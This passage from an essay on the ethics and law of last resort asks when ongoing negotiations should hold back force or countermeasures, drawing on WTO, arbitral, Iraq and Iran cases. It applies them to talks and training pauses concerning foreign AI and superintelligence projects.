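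The presumption view accepts that judgment and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act. It seems reasonable to demand evidence of bad faith first, because parties who keep negotiating may know something about each other's limits that outsiders don't, and an attack will probably end their talks. But such evidence is nearly always disputed, since hard bargaining can look like a sham.

The odds view is the most plausible account of why talks matter. Talks with no chance of success save nobody, so an untried proposal with a good chance is a better reason to hold back than a famous negotiation with none. Lazar's comparison of harms would lead to the same conclusion. But an actor that wants to strike can claim that the chance of agreement is only 2 per cent, and nobody can prove the figure wrong, especially once the strike has ended the talks.

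The odds view and the presumption view are compatible. The odds view explains what makes waiting worthwhile, while the presumption view is a rule for people who can't rely on their own estimates of the odds. The presumption should therefore be stronger when the actor has more to gain from a low estimate of those odds and when the act would be harder to undo.

### Shrimp and sea turtles

The World Trade Organization has ruled on a unilateral measure both before and during serious talks. A 1989 American law banned shrimp imports from countries whose fishing boats did not protect sea turtles from drowning in their nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban, and in *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (1998), the organisation's Appellate Body accepted that it served conservation but held that the United States had applied it in a discriminatory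 way.

The judges faulted the United States partly for how it had negotiated. It had agreed a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had made no comparable effort with the four complainants before barring their shrimp. The judges treated that treaty as proof that a cooperative alternative had been reasonably available. According to Quimbee's *United States—Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products*, they also objected that exporting countries had to adopt essentially the same policies as the United States.

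The American government then made its rules more flexible and opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean and in Southeast Asia, but kept the ban. Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States should have concluded an agreement first. The WTO Appellate Body (2001) disagreed, because that requirement would have given every country in the talks a veto over the American measure. According to the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), the ban could stay as long as the United States showed "ongoing serious good faith efforts" to reach an agreement.

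The 2001 ruling is hard to reconcile with the bar view, since the ban lawfully stayed in place while talks continued. It also doesn't follow the odds view, because the judges examined how hard the United States had tried, not how likely it was to succeed. But the rulings don't establish a general duty to negotiate before acting alone. The United States lost in 1998 largely because it had treated some countries better than others, a complaint that would have been weaker if it had negotiated with nobody.

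### Countermeasures during a dispute

A countermeasure is an act that would normally breach a state's obligations but is lawful because it responds to another state's earlier breach. The classic case began on 3 May 1978, when French authorities refused to let passengers leave a Pan American plane in Paris. The airline had moved them to a smaller aircraft in London, and France thought a 1946 agreement forbade this. The United States proposed arbitration the next day. Within a week it also began the procedure for an order to stop French airlines flying from Paris to the American west coast through Montreal, and it issued the order on 31 May. The two governments signed an arbitration agreement in July, and the order never took effect.

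The *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978) rejected France's objection that the United States had retaliated while the two were still trying to settle their dispute. The arbitral tribunal could find no rule against countermeasures during negotiations, especially when the state taking them also offers a faster way to settle the matter. It warned that retaliation easily escalates and should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". Once a tribunal can act, however, states lose the right to start new countermeasures to the extent that the tribunal has the means to protect both sides.

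The International Law Commission built on this award in Article 52 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Before taking countermeasures, an injured state must call on the other state to stop its breach, give notice of what it plans to do, and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice for urgent measures that preserve its rights, such as freezing assets that the other state could withdraw within hours. It may not take countermeasures, and must suspend any it has begun, if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind the parties. It may resume them if the other state doesn't take part in the proceedings in good faith, for instance because it refuses to appear or ignores an interim order.

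Both conditions matter. A pending case doesn't protect a state that continues its breach. A political body such as the Security Council doesn't count as a tribunal, so a debate there doesn't suspend anyone's rights. Ordinary talks offer even less protection, because the injured state can't get an interim order through them.

### How far trade measures can guide cases of force

A state's right to ban shrimp imports during talks does not give it a right to bomb a laboratory during talks. The Commission's chapter on countermeasures excludes force altogether. It also requires countermeasures to be as reversible as possible, so that the parties can go back to performing their obligations. The United States could cancel its order against the French airlines, and did, but a state that has bombed a laboratory cannot undo the damage when a tribunal takes the case.

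The requirements in these rules carry over much better than the permissions. If a government owes its trading partners a serious offer before it bans imports of their shrimp, it surely owes at least that before it kills anyone. The notice requirement also carries over, because notice gives the other side a chance to reconsider, although an attacker may object that it would ruin a surprise. The Commission's rule about mistakes is also worth borrowing. Under that rule, a state takes countermeasures at its own risk, and if it was wrong about the breach, it has itself acted unlawfully, even if its belief was sincere.

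Countermeasures also require that another state has broken an obligation. No treaty forbids building superintelligence, so a government that wanted to take countermeasures against a foreign AI project would have to find some other breach. It could still lawfully take unfriendly steps that break none of its own obligations, such as ending aid or refusing to sell chips that no agreement requires it to sell.

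Force in self-defence comes under stricter rules. *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (Just Security, 2026), by a former drafter of US letters to the Security Council, explains that force is necessary only if peaceful alternatives, including diplomacy, are unavailable or exhausted. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that the state using force bears the burden of justifying it. These rules are close to the presumption view, but no court examines the evidence beforehand, and governments have interpreted "exhausted" loosely.

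### Iraq, March 2003

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, after the Security Council offered Saddam Hussein's government a final opportunity to disarm. On 7 March 2003 their head, Hans Blix, told the Council that Iraq had begun destroying a type of banned missile and that verifying the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. Ten days later President Bush said that peaceful efforts had failed again and again. He gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country, the inspectors left, and the invasion began.

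The American and British governments argued that Iraq had deceived inspectors for twelve years and was cooperating only because of the army on its border, which could not stay there indefinitely. According to the Just Security article, their legal case was that Iraq had broken the terms of an earlier ceasefire. Critics replied that the inspections were working and that Blix was asking for months, not years. The official British inquiry agreed with them in 2016, concluding that the invasion was not a last resort because peaceful options remained.

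The attackers had a point that pressure was needed, since the inspectors would probably not have got back in without the threat of war. But the attackers set the deadline themselves. Keeping the army in place would have been expensive and tiresome, and bringing part of it home would have weakened the threat, but neither would have brought an Iraqi attack any closer. An actor can't fairly claim that time is running out because it is impatient or because its own preparations are expensive.

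Unlike ordinary talks, the inspections could also establish whether the danger existed, so waiting for them was useful even if Iraq never agreed to anything else. If that benefit had been estimated honestly, the odds view would have favoured waiting too.

### Iran, June 2025

Israel struck Iran two days before a planned sixth round of talks between the United States and Iran, having concluded that Iran would never give up its nuclear programme. The sixty days President Trump had given Iran to reach a deal had just run out. The day before the attack, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had found Iran in breach of its obligations.

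The United States joined the attack on 22 June. In a *Letter dated 27 June 2025* from the US Mission to the United Nations, the US envoy wrote that the strikes occurred "because peaceful measures were exhausted" and that Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith, but also that the United States remained committed to pursuing a deal. If a deal was still possible, the diplomatic route was not exhausted in the sense used here. The best defence of the letter is that negotiation had been hopeless but became promising because the bombing changed what Iran would accept. That can happen, but it needs evidence, and Iran immediately responded by suspending the talks.

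There was also a dispute about who had acted in bad faith. Aaron David Miller, a former American diplomat, thinks Trump must have known there would be no sixth round and "continued to create the fiction" that there would be, which kept Iranian leaders off guard. If so, the United States used the appearance of diplomacy to help an attack, then justified the attack by saying diplomacy had failed. An actor that does this loses the right to cite the talks as an honest attempt.

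Israel was in a different position because it was not part of the talks. It could say their failure was not its fault. But its attack led to the cancellation of a meeting between two other governments, and a last-resort claim has to take account of routes that others are using.

### Iran, February 2026

The talks resumed in February 2026 and ended in much the same way. American and Iranian negotiators held a third round in Geneva on 26 February. Technical talks were due on 2 March and another full round later that week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its supreme leader and much of its government.

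Oman's foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, who was mediating, had flown to Washington on the Friday to ask for more time. According to CBS News' *Full Transcript* of an interview from that day, he thought Iran had agreed to keep no stockpile of enriched uranium, to dilute what it had and turn it irreversibly into fuel, and to accept full inspections. He thought the parties could agree on broad terms at once and carry them out within about three months.

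American officials described the same talks as a dead end. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran strikes spark accusations of bad-faith diplomatic negotiations* (2026), one official says that Iran met their proposals with "games, tricks, stalling tactics", and another says that it refused an offer of free nuclear fuel forever in exchange for ending uranium enrichment. The Times of Israel's *US officials say diplomatic path was at dead end* (2026) reports their view that Iran was insisting on keeping the means to build a weapon while promising not to build one. The American ambassador then told the Security Council, in a *Letter dated 10 March 2026* from the US Mission to the United Nations, that peaceful measures had "once again been attempted and exhausted". By that account, peaceful measures had been exhausted twice in nine months, so they had probably only stalled the first time.

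Critics blamed the American side. The Just Security article notes that Trump had withdrawn from the previous nuclear deal in 2018 and that few career diplomats or technical experts took part in the new talks. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026) makes a similar complaint. Brett Bruen, a former State Department official, thought the talks looked like "a ruse". But Nate Swanson, who had worked on the 2025 negotiations, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they were not a feint, and that a deal was never close because the two sides wanted different things.

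On the bar view, the attack was plainly wrong because two more meetings were scheduled. The presumption view requires more argument but leads to the same verdict. Refusing free fuel isn't bad faith, since a government can sincerely want a deal and still reject a particular offer. There was also no good evidence that time was running out. Albusaidi said that Iran was not enriching uranium at the time, and the American secretary of state had said the same. Trump's envoy had warned that Iran was perhaps a week from having material for a bomb, but Albusaidi replied that experts thought this a misreading. According to the Just Security article, the attack was reportedly timed to take advantage of a chance to kill the supreme leader. That was an opportunity for a particular attack, which is different from the last chance to avert a danger.

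The odds view gives no clear answer, because the people closest to the talks disagreed widely. Albusaidi and Swanson may both have been right, since Iran could have conceded a lot on stockpiles and nothing on enrichment, which the Americans cared about most. Anyone who relies only on the odds has to choose between the estimate of a mediator, who wants to think that mediation is succeeding, and that of an attacker, who wants to justify attacking.

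The later history is mixed. The two sides reached a ceasefire in April, but American aircraft struck Iran again in June while they were negotiating a longer settlement. The Iranian government called the strikes criminal and said they made the ceasefire "meaningless", according to its own broadcaster, Press TV (*‘Criminal’ US strikes clear breach of international law, makes ceasefire ‘meaningless’*, 2026). Six days later the two presidents signed a memorandum, which held for about three weeks. In November, the Hindustan Times reported that Araghchi was still accusing the United States of breaking the UN Charter (*Iran's foreign minister Abbas Araghchi accuses US and Israel*, 2026).

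Even when strikes don't end the talks, they may make the next agreement harder to reach. Bruen expected foreign leaders to become reluctant to make real concessions to the United States, and Swanson thought the 2025 strikes had already made Iran's supreme leader more stubborn. This is good evidence for part of the bar view, since the damage extends beyond the talks that the attacker interrupts.

### Which talks about AI would count

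If a state is considering force against a foreign AI project while the project's government is negotiating with others, the talks should count against a last-resort claim only to the extent that they could avert the danger the state fears. The existing dialogue between the United States and China covers incidents and the assessment of models, so by itself it wouldn't defeat a last-resort claim about superintelligence, even on the bar view. If talks about an unrelated danger were enough to defeat the claim, two governments could rule out action against any danger by meeting regularly about a different one.

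But ignoring every negotiation on a related subject would be too strict. The Americans wanted Iran's missiles on the agenda, and Albusaidi hoped to settle the nuclear question first and move the rest to a regional dialogue. Similarly, officials who meet about AI incidents could later discuss limits. An actor who says those officials will never agree to a limit should explain why nobody has used the meetings to ask them.

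The talks must also include the parties whose agreement would decide the outcome, but they need not include everyone with an interest. Negotiations between Washington and Beijing alone would matter a great deal, and much more than a fifty-country conference without them. The talks can count even if the actor claiming last resort is not part of them. Protesters who sabotaged a laboratory during serious talks on a limit would, like Israel in 2025, be risking a chance of agreement that belonged partly to other people.

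When we ask whether talks can finish in time, we should consider the earliest useful agreement they could produce. A full treaty on superintelligence, with inspectors and a list of banned research, might take years. An agreement not to start any larger training runs for six months could be reached much sooner, as long as each side had some way to check on the other. If it held, it would give negotiators more time to finish the treaty.

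Waiting is more dangerous if development continues during the talks, because the chance to act may disappear. If all the relevant projects paused, that risk would nearly vanish, and even a small chance of agreement would justify waiting. If they continue at full speed, the talks have to be more promising to justify waiting. The Commission's rule is similar, since a pending case protects a state from countermeasures only if it has stopped its breach.

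A company can keep training models during negotiations without acting in bad faith. It has broken no promise if nobody asked it to stop, and it may fear that a rival will overtake it. Continued training weakens the presumption in favour of waiting because it makes delay riskier, but it is weak evidence of whether the company would accept a fair agreement.

### A pause as a test of good faith

Those who doubt that a developer or a government is negotiating in good faith could test this by proposing that everyone pause the most dangerous work for a fixed period during the talks. A party that only wants to gain time should dislike the proposal, because the pause would stop it from continuing that work while it negotiates.

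Suppose there is an even chance that a developer sincerely wants an agreement. Suppose also that a sincere developer would accept a short, inspected pause 60 per cent of the time, and an insincere developer 10 per cent of the time. On these invented figures, accepting raises the chance that the developer is sincere to about 86 per cent, while refusing lowers it only to about 31 per cent. Refusal is weak evidence of insincerity here because sincere parties can have good reasons to refuse. They may distrust the inspectors, fear a competitor outside the pause, or think the terms favour whoever is ahead.

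Acceptance is much weaker evidence of sincerity if nobody checks compliance. An insincere developer might then accept half the time, planning to cheat, and acceptance would raise the chance that a developer is sincere to only about 55 per cent. Acceptance is also weaker evidence if the pause covers too little. Iran agreed in 2003 to suspend uranium enrichment while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. Its chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, later told colleagues that Iran had used the calm to finish a plant at Isfahan that prepared uranium for enrichment. An AI company could likewise stop its largest training runs and move the same researchers to work on better algorithms.

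During the nuclear test-ban talks, the two sides paused testing for a long period without inspections. The Soviet Union ended the pause in 1961 with a large series of explosions that it had clearly prepared in advance. Kennedy said the following March that he would never again offer an uninspected moratorium. Anyone judging Soviet good faith by the pause would have had some reason to find it lacking. Yet the Soviet Union signed the test-ban treaty less than two years after it resumed testing. A broken pause is a good reason to demand inspections next time, but it doesn't show that the talks are hopeless.

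Kennedy also showed that a pause can begin with one side. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and Khrushchev proposed the treaty's eventual terms three weeks later. Other things had changed by then, so the announcement may have had little influence on the proposal. It carried little risk, because the United States could resume if anyone else tested. A leading AI developer that stopped work alone would risk more, since it might not notice a rival's secret training run in time.

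Whoever is considering decisive action should also pause. The United States sent what Trump called a "massive Armada" towards Iran before the February talks, and Iranian officials had to negotiate while wondering whether they were about to be bombed. A state that asks others to stop building during talks could promise not to attack while they comply, and name in advance the breaches that would end its promise. If it refuses, others have reason to doubt that it regards force as a last resort.
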